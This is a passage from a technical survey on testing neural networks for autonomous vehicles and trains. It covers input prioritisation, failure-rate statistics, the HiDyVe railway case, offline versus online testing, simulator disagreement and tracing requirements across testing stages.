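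A mutant and a real fault can't score as very similar if one causes many more wrong answers than the other. If a mutant causes ten wrong answers and the real fault causes 100, their similarity can't exceed 0.1, even if the real fault also causes all ten. DeepCrime is designed to avoid faults that are too easy to detect, and on four programs the real fault caused roughly 4 to 120 times as many wrong answers as DeepCrime's mutants. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that severe faults are overrepresented in collections of real faults because developers are more likely to notice and report them.

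Subtle mutants still help improve a test set because they show which small faults would go unnoticed. In *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found that how hard a mutant is to detect is largely independent of how closely it resembles a real fault. The mutants most useful for finding gaps in a test set may therefore not give a good estimate of how many real faults it would catch.

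So far, TensorMutation works only on classifiers made of fully connected layers, the largest with 0.67 million connections. Three programs with 6.9 million connections or more needed too much memory and time. For the convolutional networks that usually process camera images, testers still have to choose between changing the weights and doing the training runs.

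## Choosing which inputs to label and how many tests to run

A camera that records ten pictures a second produces 36,000 in an hour. A network can process all of them, but people can label only a few. Which ones to label depends on what the testers want to know. Labelling the pictures the network is most likely to get wrong exposes faults quickly but doesn't show how often the network fails in use. Labelling a sample that represents everyday use does show this, but most of the labels go to pictures the network gets right.

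Hu, Guo and colleagues survey 90 papers in *Test Optimization in DNN Testing* and define the two aims of choosing a fixed number of inputs to label. In fault detection, testers look for the subset on which the network is least accurate. In performance estimation, they look for the subset on which its accuracy is closest to its accuracy on the whole collection. Researchers often blur the difference, and the 46 papers on fault detection use 14 different names for it, including "test selection".

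### Ranking inputs by uncertainty

Most classifiers end with a softmax layer, which gives each class a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers add up to 1. Testers can read these numbers as the network's probabilities for the classes and label the inputs with the least clear answers first. The Gini score, which Feng and colleagues proposed in *DeepGini*, measures how unclear an answer is:

Gini score = 1 − sum of the squared class probabilities

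An even split of probability between two classes scores 0.5, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.18, and complete certainty scores 0. The calculation needs neither labels nor training data. One simpler score subtracts the highest probability from 1, and another subtracts the gap between the two highest probabilities from 1.

With two classes, all three scores put the inputs in the same order, because each depends only on the higher probability. With more classes they can disagree:

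| Class probabilities | Gini score | 1 − highest | 1 − gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The Gini score ranks the second input as more uncertain, and the other two scores rank the first one higher.

In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared 39 ranking methods on four classification tasks. They repeated each experiment with 100 separately trained networks, because chance in training can change the result. The original DeepGini experiments used adversarial examples, which favour the Gini score because an attack typically stops as soon as a wrong class becomes the most probable, when the top probabilities are still close together. Weiss and Tonella instead added realistic alterations, such as noise, blur and typing errors.

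They scored each ranking by how early the failing inputs appear:

score ≈ 1 − average position of the failing inputs ÷ number of inputs

A random order scores about 50 per cent. These are some of the results:

| Ranking by | Digits | Digits, with altered ones | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews | Time for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini score | 98.2% | 87.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| 1 − highest probability | 98.2% | 88.1% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 1 s |
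| Distance-based surprise | 92.5% | 69.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 1,060 s |
| Strong activation coverage | 51.3% | 70.4% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 37 s |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 38.6% | 45.0% | 48.6% | 26.5% | 11 s |

The Gini score beat coverage and surprise on every task, confirming the original finding, but it had no significant advantage over using just the highest probability. Surprise, which compares hidden outputs with those from training, did better than chance here but took far longer to compute.

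Scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable. The CIFAR-10 networks got about 31 per cent of the pictures wrong, and even a perfect ranking can't put all of those in first place, so the best possible score was about 85 per cent. For digits, the best possible score was over 99 per cent.

Neuron coverage was worse than random on film reviews. Reversing its order would have given 73.5 per cent, as good as the Gini score, but a tester without labels could not know that the order needed reversing.

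Ranking helped much less in choosing inputs for retraining. On CIFAR-10 with altered pictures, accuracy after retraining was 65.7 per cent with randomly chosen inputs and 66.2 per cent with inputs chosen by Gini score. On altered film reviews, choosing inputs by distance-based surprise worked slightly better than choosing them by Gini score.

Many papers report a different measure, the share of all failures that a method finds. Hu and colleagues warn that this measure misleads when there are more failures than testers can label. If a network fails on 1,000 pictures and testers can label 200, even a perfect method finds only 20 per cent of the failures.

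### Confident errors

Ranking by uncertainty puts confident mistakes at the bottom of the list. If a network assigns "no pedestrian" a probability of 0.98 for a picture of a child in fog, the picture's Gini score is only 0.04, and testers may never label it.

The small network makes such mistakes too. It has a single output, so its answer is least certain when the output is near 0. It misclassifies (1, 0.99) with an output of −0.97, but classifies input a correctly with an output of 0.7. A tester who starts with the outputs closest to 0 would reach a before the misclassified input.

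A high ranking score can hide this problem. Suppose a network gets 100 of 10,000 pictures wrong, and a method ranks 95 of them first and the other five last. The method still scores about 94.5 per cent, even though the last five, which the network got wrong with high confidence, may be the most dangerous.

Weiss and Tonella caution that softmax values usually understate the probability of a fault and that adversarial examples easily make them misleading. They also leave the diversity of the selected tests to future work, since a ranking may put many near-copies of one difficult scene at the top. Labelling some randomly chosen pictures with high-confidence predictions is a sensible precaution.

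### Sampling for a failure rate

To estimate how often a network fails in use, testers need an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes assigning a probability to every class of conditions and drawing test cases according to those probabilities, instead of choosing them combinatorially. In its example, a picture shows a dog with probability 3/7 and a third of the dogs are black, so the class "black dog" has probability 1/7.

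The second factor has to be the share among dogs, not among all animals, because conditions often occur together. If one picture in 20 shows an unlit road and 4 per cent of those show fog, one picture in 500 shows both. That is four times the share in the earlier example, where fog and unlit roads were independent.

The simplest design draws pictures at random from recordings of normal use. Its weakness is that rare conditions hardly appear. The alternative is to sample each condition separately and weight the results by the profile:

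failure rate = sum over all conditions of (probability of the condition × failure rate in it)

The earlier pedestrian example had miss rates of 1 per cent in ordinary conditions, 30 per cent in fog and about 1.3 per cent overall, with 1 per cent of pedestrians in fog. With 1,000 labels, the standard errors, which indicate the typical size of the sampling error, are:

| Pictures labelled | Error in the overall rate | Error in the rate for fog |
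|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random, about 10 in fog | 0.36 points | 14 points |
| 956 ordinary, 44 in fog | 0.33 points | 7 points |
| 500 ordinary, 500 in fog | 0.44 points | 2 points |

Labelling 500 foggy pictures makes the overall estimate slightly worse but the estimate for fog much better. Without the weights, the estimated failure rate from that sample would be 15.5 per cent.

Testers can correct a sample chosen by uncertainty in the same way, provided every picture had a known chance of selection. Say a network is uncertain about 1,000 of 10,000 pictures. The testers label all 1,000 and find 80 failures. They also label a random sample of 450 from the other 9,000 and find two more. Each of the 450 represents 20 pictures, so the estimate is 80 + 2 × 20 = 120 failures, or 1.2 per cent. Without the correction, it would be 82 out of 1,450, or 5.7 per cent.

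The estimate is still rough, because two failures in 450 are compatible with up to about 125 among the 9,000, which would raise the overall failure rate to about 2 per cent. If the testers had labelled only the uncertain pictures, they could not have learned anything about the rest by weighting the results.

### How many tests are enough

If a network fails each independent test with probability p, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000 and n = 2,995, this is 5 per cent. About 3,000 tests without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, because a network at or above that rate would pass them all at most one time in 20. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is approximately 3/n. Supporting a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests, all with correct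 labels.

The upper limit on the failure rate can still be calculated when some tests fail, but each failure raises it. Five failures in 10,000 tests give an observed failure rate of 0.0005 and an upper limit of about 0.00105, slightly above a target of 1 in 1,000. Five failures in about 10,500 tests would meet the target.

A test plan that allows no failures is the cheapest, but it also rejects many good networks. The last column shows how often a network that fails only once in 2,000 tests would pass:

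| Failures allowed | Tests needed for 1 in 1,000 | Chance that the better network passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they begin with the first row and move down one each time the network fails the plan, a network with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 9 per cent chance of passing within the first three rows, rather than 5 per cent. Trying more rows would raise the chance further.

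### What breaks the calculation

Video frames are the most tempting source of cheap tests, and they aren't independent. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames last 100 seconds. If they come from ten clips and the network either handles a whole clip or fails on all of it, there are only ten tests, and ten passes support a failure rate below 26 per cent. For weaker dependence, a common approximation is:

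effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of frames per clip and r is the correlation between failures in the same clip. Even with r = 0.1, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to only about 97 independent tests, and the upper limit is about 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

A change in the operational profile changes the failure rate of an unchanged network. If the share of pedestrians in fog rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the failure rate in the example rises from 1.3 to about 2.5 per cent. Testers who recorded only an average have to test again, because recalculating the rate requires separate results for fog.

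Retraining produces a different network, so tests that the old network passed don't count towards the new one's limit. Rerunning those tests takes little work because the inputs are already labelled, but it is valid only if the developers haven't used the results. Once they have trained on the failures, or changed settings until the failures disappeared, the test set no longer represents unseen inputs.

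Choosing among networks has a similar effect. If 20 candidates each fail on average once in 1,000 tests and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes 3,000 tests without a failure is 64 per cent. Requiring about 6,000 failure-free tests per candidate reduces that chance to 5 per cent. Alternatively, testers can select the network on one test set and measure its failure rate on a fresh one.

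### A worked case from the railways

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues planned such tests for driverless freight trains, whose network has to detect obstacles on the track. The dangerous failure is a missed obstacle. The report is part of HiDyVe, a German research project led by Airbus.

The acceptable rate of such misses depends on the rest of the system. In the reliability model of Peleska and colleagues, each detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The system combines three modules and falls back to a safe state unless all three agree. For each module, the model assigns a failure probability to sensing, perception, communication and voting. These probabilities are estimates that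 railway experts considered plausible, not measurements.

A single module misses between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent of obstacles in this model. Peleska and colleagues calculate that the three modules together would have less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours on trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They conclude that the network itself may miss up to 4 per cent of obstacles.

This allowance depends on the channels failing independently. Shared errors matter here, as they do when testers compare two networks, and combining three modules magnifies their effect. If every channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles and all errors are independent, all three modules miss the same obstacle about four times in a billion. If half of each channel's misses coincide with those of the other channel in its module, the rate is about 2,000 times higher, even if the three modules remain independent of each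 other.

The modest target makes testing feasible. According to Peleska and colleagues, Shi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that demonstrating an error probability of 10⁻¹² would take about 10¹³ samples. The HiDyVe report rejects 10⁻¹² as a target because no current training method is known to guarantee an error probability below 1 per cent.

For a plain random test, the report requires 99.9 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.1 percentage points:

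margin = 1/(2n) + 3.09 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.04, this takes 367,702 pictures of obstacles, mostly because the margin is so narrow. If a network missed 2 per cent of the obstacles in the test, about 520 independent pictures would be enough to put the upper limit below 4 per cent.

Peleska and colleagues have a more basic objection to the plain test. Obstacles that look different to people may not be independent samples for the network, and nobody can show that the tests exercise all its relevant neurons and connections. They therefore divide the possible pictures into classes by analysing the network. Pictures belong to the same class if a path of small changes leads from one to the other without changing the network's result. The procedure then has four steps:

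1. Find the classes in the training and validation pictures, and estimate how often each occurs.
2. Draw random batches of test pictures, each large enough to contain every known class.
3. Calculate the share of missed obstacles in each batch, and use the mean and the spread to set an upper limit.
4. Work out how common an undiscovered class could be, given that no test picture belonged to one.

The second step is an instance of the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to collect every kind of coupon. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) had already suggested using it to look for undetected classes of obstacles.

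No public collection of real railway obstacles existed, so the HiDyVe report uses invented numbers. It assumes 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 of false alarms, each with a probability of about 0.00012, and two large groups of correct answers. Collecting all of them takes 52,617 pictures on average:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/330) ÷ 0.00012 ≈ 52,600

A batch of average size would often miss a class, so the report uses five batches of 90,000. With a mean of 2 per cent missed obstacles and a standard deviation of 0.025 points between batches, the upper limit is 2.08 per cent. (The report prints 2.09.)

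The extra analysis still requires a representative sample. The estimate is still the share of missed obstacles among randomly drawn pictures, as in the plain test, but it needs 450,000 pictures instead of about 368,000. The classes add a check that every known kind of failure appeared in every batch.

The report uses simulations to conclude that an undiscovered class can have a probability of at most about 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling also gives this limit, because a class with that probability would be absent from all 450,000 pictures only about 1 per cent of the time. But the limit applies only to the kinds of pictures in the sample. If none of the recordings contains fog, the calculation puts no limit on what the network misses in fog.

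Peleska and colleagues expect to need many artificially altered pictures to reach these numbers. If the 450,000 pictures were 100 versions each of 4,500 originals, they might count as only 4,500 independent tests. The upper limit would then be about 2.7 per cent, still below the 4 per cent that the system tolerates. This assumes that the altered pictures represent the obstacles and conditions that trains meet.

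## Moving from tests of the network to tests of the system

Peleska and colleagues used a model of the whole train system to derive the error rate allowed for its neural network, but they planned to test only the network, on stored images. Later tests have to show whether the network gives the same outputs on the vehicle's own computer, how the rest of the software handles its errors, and how those errors affect where the vehicle ends up.

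### Converting the network to the target computer

Developers often have to shrink a network to fit the computer in a vehicle. They may store its numbers with fewer digits (quantisation) or delete weights that contribute little (pruning). A compiler then translates the network into instructions for the target processor and may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Any of these steps can change the network's answers, even though developers don't intend them to.

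The original network serves as the oracle, so this comparison needs no labels. Testers run both versions on the same inputs and count the differences:

disagreement rate = inputs on which the two versions give different answers ÷ all inputs

The small network is simple enough for a tester to calculate the rate exactly. If the target computer rounds the hidden values to one decimal place, the class changes for 4.1 per cent of all possible inputs. In most of these cases x1 exceeds x2 by less than 0.05, so the difference rounds to zero. The share of wrong answers rises from 4.2 to 8.1 per cent. A tester who compared the two versions only on inputs a, b and c would miss these changes.

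Comparing accuracy before and after conversion is not enough. If conversion makes 50 correct answers out of 10,000 wrong and corrects 50 others, accuracy stays the same even though 1 per cent of the answers have changed. All 50 new errors could be on images of children in fog.

Two versions of a network can agree on every test picture and still disagree in use. The two versions that Odena and Goodfellow compared agreed on every test picture but disagreed on many altered ones. If 10,000 independent pictures represent everyday use and the versions agree on all of them, the disagreement rate is below 0.03 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At ten pictures a second, that limit still allows up to about 11 changed answers an hour.

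Testers learn more if they compare the numerical outputs as well as the final answers. If a pedestrian score falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the class stays the same, but a slightly darker picture might now change it. For a steering network, testers can record the largest difference in degrees and whether the differences are mostly in one direction. They should run the converted network on the real processor, because an emulator on a desktop computer may round differently.

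### Errors that pass from one module to the next

Other software can compensate for a network's errors. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of pictures, and a tracking program keeps the pedestrian on its list if the detector found them in at least three of the last five pictures. The tracker loses the pedestrian 0.9 per cent of the time if the misses are independent, but almost 10 per cent of the time if they come in long runs, as when fog hides the pedestrian for several seconds.

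Other software can also make an error worse. If a detector draws the box around a 120 km/h sign slightly too narrow, a second network that processes the contents of the box may classify the sign as 20 km/h.

The rail inspection system that Chowdhury and D'Souza tested has this structure. A detector looks for signals, signs and other objects, and passes some of them to one of five classifiers, such as one that reads speed limits. Chowdhury and D'Souza altered railway pictures with noise, blur and artificial weather, and recorded which networks ran and what each one produced. They used metamorphic relations to decide whether a network's output had changed too much, and calculated:

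failure contribution = system failures in which this network broke its relation ÷ all system failures

Each network's share of the blame is its contribution divided by the sum over all networks. In fog, the detector's share was 0.45, the speed-sign classifier's was 0.30 and the main-signal classifier's was 0.10. The detector also had the largest share for each of the other nine alterations in the published table. The other three classifiers never ran, so the experiment provides no evidence about them. The shares for each alteration should add up to 1, but the published ones add up to between 0.10 and 1.05, so they are useful only as a rough ranking.

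A bigger limitation is the definition of a system failure. The system counts as failing whenever any network breaks its relation, so an error that the next module would have compensated for counts as much as one that endangers the vehicle. A detector that lost every sign in fog would still pass, because its relation requires only that every detection in the altered picture was already there in the original. The algorithm can also count a fault against a classifier that ran on the original picture but not on the altered one, so it may attribute the detector's miss to the classifier. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe the scores as correlations, not causes.

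Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, judge each module by what it received from the modules before it. They tested Pylot, a driving system with four modules: perception finds objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control steers and brakes. Each module has its own oracle:

- Perception: compare the detected objects with their true positions in the simulator.
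- Prediction: shift each object's true path by perception's error, then compare it with the predicted path.
- Planning: check whether the planned path hits an object where the earlier modules expected it to be.
- Control: compare the car's movement with the plan.

A planner that correctly avoids a wrongly placed car therefore passes. Wang and colleagues attribute a collision to a module only if it alone made an error shortly before the collision. Two existing scenario generators produced 363 collisions in Pylot, and 237 of them (65 per cent) did not meet this condition, typically because several modules had made errors. Developers will often have more than one module to repair.

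### Offline and online testing

Offline testing runs a network on stored inputs and compares its outputs with labels. Online testing puts the network in control of a vehicle, usually a simulated one, and checks what the vehicle does. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) compared these methods on two steering networks in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, which they describe as the first empirical study of the question. They explain that each steering command changes the camera's view a moment later, so small errors can accumulate online but not offline.

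The larger study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), added a third network and used 90 simulated scenarios, enough to cover every pair of values of 32 attributes such as road type and weather. In offline testing, a network failed a scenario if its average absolute steering error was 2.5° or more. In online testing, it failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

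| Network | Online failures, of 90 | Of these, missed offline | Offline failures, of 90 | Of these, confirmed online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 15 | 15 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 24 | 23 |

Offline testing missed 150 of the 224 online failures, or 67 per cent. In one scenario the error stayed below 1° in every picture, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

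In the other direction, 74 of the 76 offline failures were also online failures, so the abstract's claim that large errors "always" led to violations is nearly right. Both exceptions were close to the limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car would have strayed further on a longer road.

This second result is less impressive given that the cars failed in 83 per cent of all runs. They failed in 97 per cent of runs after an offline failure and 77 per cent after an offline pass, so passing offline was hardly any reassurance for these three networks.

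The number of missed failures also depends on the 2.5° limit, which Ul Haq and colleagues derived from a car that drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. These figures fit a car travelling in a straight line, 2.5° off course. If the front wheels stay 2.5° off, the car keeps turning, and one with 2.7 metres between its axles ends up about 4 metres to the side in the same time. A drift of one metre would then correspond to a steering error of only about 0.6°.

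A limit of 0.6° would catch more failures but would probably reject almost everything, because the networks' average errors on ordinary recorded pictures were between 0.85° and 1.4°. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving their limit changes the counts but not the conclusions.

They also looked for conditions under which testers could rely on offline results and skip online tests in simulation. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting when offline and online results would agree was right 71 per cent of the time.

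### Why the same average error can be harmless or dangerous

An average of absolute errors ignores their direction. Take the car from the earlier steering example, which has 2.7 metres between its axles, drives at 54 km/h and has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. Its network processes ten pictures a second, and every steering angle is wrong by exactly 1°:

| Direction of the errors | Average absolute error | Largest distance from the centre within 2 seconds |
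|---|---|---|
| Right in every picture | 1° | 2.9 m |
| Right, left, left, right, and so on | 1° | 0.015 m |

With the persistent error, the car leaves its lane after about 1.1 seconds. With the alternating one, nobody in the car would notice.

The table assumes that the network doesn't react when the car drifts. Suppose the network has the same persistent error of 1° but also steers back by 2° for every metre the car is off centre. Half a metre from the centre, the correction cancels the error, and the car can stay there, inside its lane, provided it doesn't overshoot. Pictures taken from the middle of the lane can't show whether a network makes this correction.

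With this in mind, a result from *MoDitector* that seems to contradict Ul Haq and colleagues is easier to understand. Wang and colleagues took 100 scenarios that Pylot handled without failing and added random noise to the output of one module at a time. They repeated each experiment three times. On average, the system failed in these shares of the runs:

| Module | Small noise | Medium noise | Large noise |
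|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (10, 20 or 50%) | 3% | 4% | 19% |
| Prediction (0.1, 0.5 or 1 m) | 1% | 17% | 45% |
| Planning (0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 m) | 3% | 15% | 31% |

The paper reports 6 per cent for medium noise in perception, but its three runs average 4 per cent. The system still worked in most runs, even under the noise that Wang and colleagues call extreme. In the steering study, nearly every large error coincided with a failure.

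Both results can be true because the errors were of different kinds. Ul Haq and colleagues measured the networks' own errors, and a network that misjudges a bend is likely to misjudge it in picture after picture. Random noise keeps changing direction, so much of it cancels out, as in the second row of the steering example.

The systems also differ. A steering network's output controls the wheels directly. In Pylot, a misplaced box around a distant car may not affect the path, and the planner can choose a new path a moment later. Wang and colleagues also measured failure by collisions, which require an obstacle, whereas a car can drift a metre off centre on an empty road. They started from scenarios that the system could handle, so there was some safety margin before an error would cause a collision.

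Neither study gives a general rate at which network errors become system failures, so testers have to measure it for their own system. They should inject persistent errors as well as random noise, for example by shifting every detected car half a metre in the same direction for two seconds. In offline tests of a steering network, they can also average the signed errors over each second of driving, which separates the two rows of the steering example.

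### Searching for dangerous scenarios

One scenario took Ul Haq and colleagues up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate, so testers can't run millions of them as they can with stored pictures. Search-based scenario generation uses the result of each run to choose the next ones. It describes a scenario by a list of numbers and scores each run by how close it came to a failure:

```
scenarios = a random selection
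repeat until time runs out:
    run the new scenarios in the simulator
    score each one, e.g. by the car's largest distance from the lane centre
    keep the scenarios with the highest scores
    combine and alter them to make new ones
report all scenarios that failed
```

For lane keeping, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, describe a road by the angles and lengths of its segments. The program combines two roads by swapping their ends, and alters a road by slightly changing an angle or a length. It replaces impossible roads, such as those that cross themselves.

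The choice of score determines which failures the search finds. A search that only tries to bring the car close to a collision will mostly expose whichever module is weakest. *MoDitector* therefore uses a score for one chosen module:

score = error of the chosen module − average error of the other modules − smallest distance to another object

With this score, Wang and colleagues found about 217 collisions that they could attribute to a single module, compared with 79 for the best existing generator. The existing generators were not designed to find such collisions, so the comparison shows that the score works as intended, but not that the search finds more collisions overall.

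Near misses are a promising place to start looking for failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, which takes a simulation that ended without a failure and looks for moments when another road user nearly got in the car's way. It then runs altered versions of a short scene around each of the riskiest moments. In one example, a slow vehicle crosses the car's path just too late to be hit, and replacing it with a faster vehicle leads to a collision.

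Foresee found 38 per cent more failures than the same procedure did when SelfOracle chose the moments, and 129 per cent more than when the moments were random. SelfOracle is the autoencoder check from the studies of invalid pictures, used here to predict misbehaviour. Adding Foresee to an existing fuzzer, DriveFuzz, raised the number of failures it found by up to 94 per cent.

Naziri and colleagues consider the altered scenes realistic because all changes stay within the simulator's limits. But one change gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle from the whole range that the simulator accepts. If that vehicle suddenly swerves from the next lane into the car being tested, no driver could avoid the collision, and the driving system has done nothing wrong. Generated scenarios need to be checked for unavoidable collisions, just as generated pictures need to have their labels checked.

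### When simulators disagree

The simulator itself may cause a test failure. Sorokin and colleagues ran the same type of lane-keeping system in three simulators, on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. Possible reasons include different physics, bugs, and poor timing between the simulator and the driving software. Repeated runs in the same simulator can also end differently.

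Sorokin and colleagues' method, MultiSim, runs every scenario in two simulators during the search. It favours scenarios in which the car comes close to failing in both simulators and the two give similar results. They then reran a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as confirmed only if the car failed every time. On average, they confirmed 70 per cent of the failures from MultiSim, compared with 65 per cent from an earlier method that searches in each simulator separately and merges the results, and 47 per cent from searching in a single simulator.

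Individual results varied widely around these averages. With BeamNG and Donkey as the pair, the share was 99 and 98 per cent for two of the driving networks but 25 per cent for the third. A higher share also doesn't necessarily mean more useful tests. For one network, six hours of searching in Udacity alone produced about as many confirmed failures as six hours with the best pair. The single simulator produced more false alarms, so the benefit of a pair depends on how much work it takes to check false alarms.

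The strict rule for confirmation also discards real problems. If a car leaves its lane in half of all runs of a scenario, it will fail all five runs only 3 per cent of the time, so the rule will almost always discard a scenario that a developer would certainly want to know about.

Agreement between simulators doesn't prove that their results hold on real roads. All three simulators showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather, so a network that fails on wet roads could pass in all of them. Testers can use agreement to decide which failures to investigate first, but they shouldn't dismiss a failure because only one simulator produced it.

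### Real hardware in the loop

In the simulations described so far, the driving software can run on an ordinary computer. A hardware-in-the-loop test runs it on the vehicle's own embedded computer, while a second computer simulates the car and its surroundings. Tests of conventional controllers end with the same kind of step. Delays matter as well as wrong answers. At 54 km/h, a car travels an extra 3 metres before it receives a command that is 0.2 seconds late.

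Testers can also introduce faults in the hardware. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, use a test bench that can delay or drop camera pictures, move a camera out of alignment, or flip single bits in the processor while the car is driving. One of the systems they tested has separate modules for perception, planning and control. It completed its task in these shares of the runs:

| Manoeuvre | 1% of pictures dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
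|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

The same fault is almost harmless when the car is following another vehicle but causes a failure nearly half the time when the car is overtaking. Testers therefore have to combine faults with manoeuvres, which multiplies the number of tests, just as combining weather with lighting does.

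Writing these tests by hand is slow, so Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write them from a normal scenario and a description of the fault. For the modular system, about 89 per cent of the resulting programs compiled and ran, compared with 55 per cent for a language model that had a single attempt and no such training. The generated tests showed the same overall trends as those written by hand. But with 10 per cent of pictures dropped during overtaking, the success rate was 62.3 per cent in the generated tests and 54.6 per cent in those written by hand, so the generated tests overstated the success rate in the most dangerous case.

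### The gap between simulation and the road

A hardware-in-the-loop test still uses simulated pictures. To see how much this matters, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of a recorded real drive that had similar steering angles, and compared each network's average error on the two. The errors differed by 0.6° on average for Komanda, 0.7° for Autumn and 2.0° for Chauffeur. Whenever the difference exceeded 2.5°, Chauffeur did worse on the simulated pictures, possibly because it had adapted too closely to the texture of real ones.

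Ul Haq and colleagues accept differences of up to 2.5° and conclude that simulated pictures are a reliable alternative to real ones. This tolerance is generous because the networks' average errors on the full set of recorded pictures were only 1.0° for Komanda, 0.85° for Autumn and 1.4° for Chauffeur. Switching to simulated pictures changed the error by more than half its usual size for Komanda and Autumn, and by more than its full usual size for Chauffeur. The recording also contained only sunny weather, so the comparison can't show whether simulated rain or snow is realistic.

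The comparison was also offline, so it did not test how a real car responds to the steering commands. Only physical trials can do that, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. It is therefore sensible to repeat a small number of simulated scenarios on a test site, including some that the car passed easily and others that it barely passed. Testers can then compare the car's path, braking distance and reaction time with the simulated ones. If the real car regularly drifts 0.3 metres further than the simulated one, every simulated pass with less than 0.3 metres to spare is in doubt.

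## How far published work connects the stages of testing

If a car brakes worse on the test track than in the simulator, the network may have to detect pedestrians earlier than its own tests required. Testers will notice this only if they have connected the stages by tracing each test to a requirement, using the results of one stage to decide what the next must test, and turning failures found late into tests at an earlier stage.

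### One requirement through all the stages

In an example with hypothetical numbers, a car drives at 54 km/h on a wet road towards a pedestrian who comes into view 40 metres ahead. The car must stop in time in all but one of 1,000 such approaches.

The engineers expect the brakes to slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, which adds 3 metres, and the computer takes 0.1 seconds to process a picture, which adds another 1.5. A picture is therefore useful only if the camera takes it at least 27 metres from the pedestrian. At ten pictures a second the car moves 1.5 metres between pictures, so the ninth picture, at 28 metres, is the last useful one. The tracking program confirms a pedestrian once the network has found them in three out of five consecutive pictures, and it has nine pictures to do this.

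Each stage can now have a test with a pass mark:

| Stage | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Count the recorded approaches by light, weather and type of pedestrian | Every possible pair of conditions appears, at distances from 28 to 40 m |
| Trained network | Run the network and the tracking rule on stored approaches | Confirmation by the ninth picture in all but 1 in 1,000 |
| Converted network | Rerun the same approaches on the car's computer | The same, with each answer within 0.1 s |
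| Integrated software | Replay raw camera recordings through the whole program | Braking command at least 25.5 m from the pedestrian, in all but 1 in 1,000 |
| Closed-loop simulation | Drive towards simulated pedestrians | The car stops in time in all but 1 in 1,000 runs |
| Physical trials | Drive towards a dummy on a wet track | The car stops within 25.5 m of the command |
| Operation | Record every late or missed braking | Each case becomes a test at an earlier stage |

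Supporting this failure rate on a test track would take about 3,000 failure-free approaches, which few teams could drive. The physical trials therefore check the assumed stopping distance instead of the failure rate.

Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in 10 per cent of pictures and the misses are independent, which is optimistic. Results from later stages then change whether it is good enough:

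| What the team knows | Last useful distance | Useful pictures | Pedestrian not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design assumptions only | 27 m | 9 | 1 in 5,900 approaches |
| The car's computer takes 0.2 s per picture | 28.5 m | 8 | 1 in 1,600 |
| The wet track also allows only 4.6 m/s² of braking | 30.5 m | 7 | 1 in 560 |

The network is the same in all three rows, but it no longer meets the requirement in the last one. Without a connection between the stages of testing, its test report would still show a pass. The team can lower the car's speed, fit a faster computer, or require the network to miss the pedestrian in no more than about 8 per cent of pictures.

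When a system fails in operation, the team has to find the earliest stage of testing that reproduces the failure. Suppose a car brakes late for someone behind a large umbrella. If the network also misses this person in the stored pictures, the team should add umbrellas to the list of conditions and to the network's test set. If the network detects the person, the tracker or the timing is probably at fault, and adding a picture to the network's test set would not expose the problem.

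### What AMLAS connects

AMLAS, or Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a process from the University of York that covers much of this chain. As Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe it, it has six stages:

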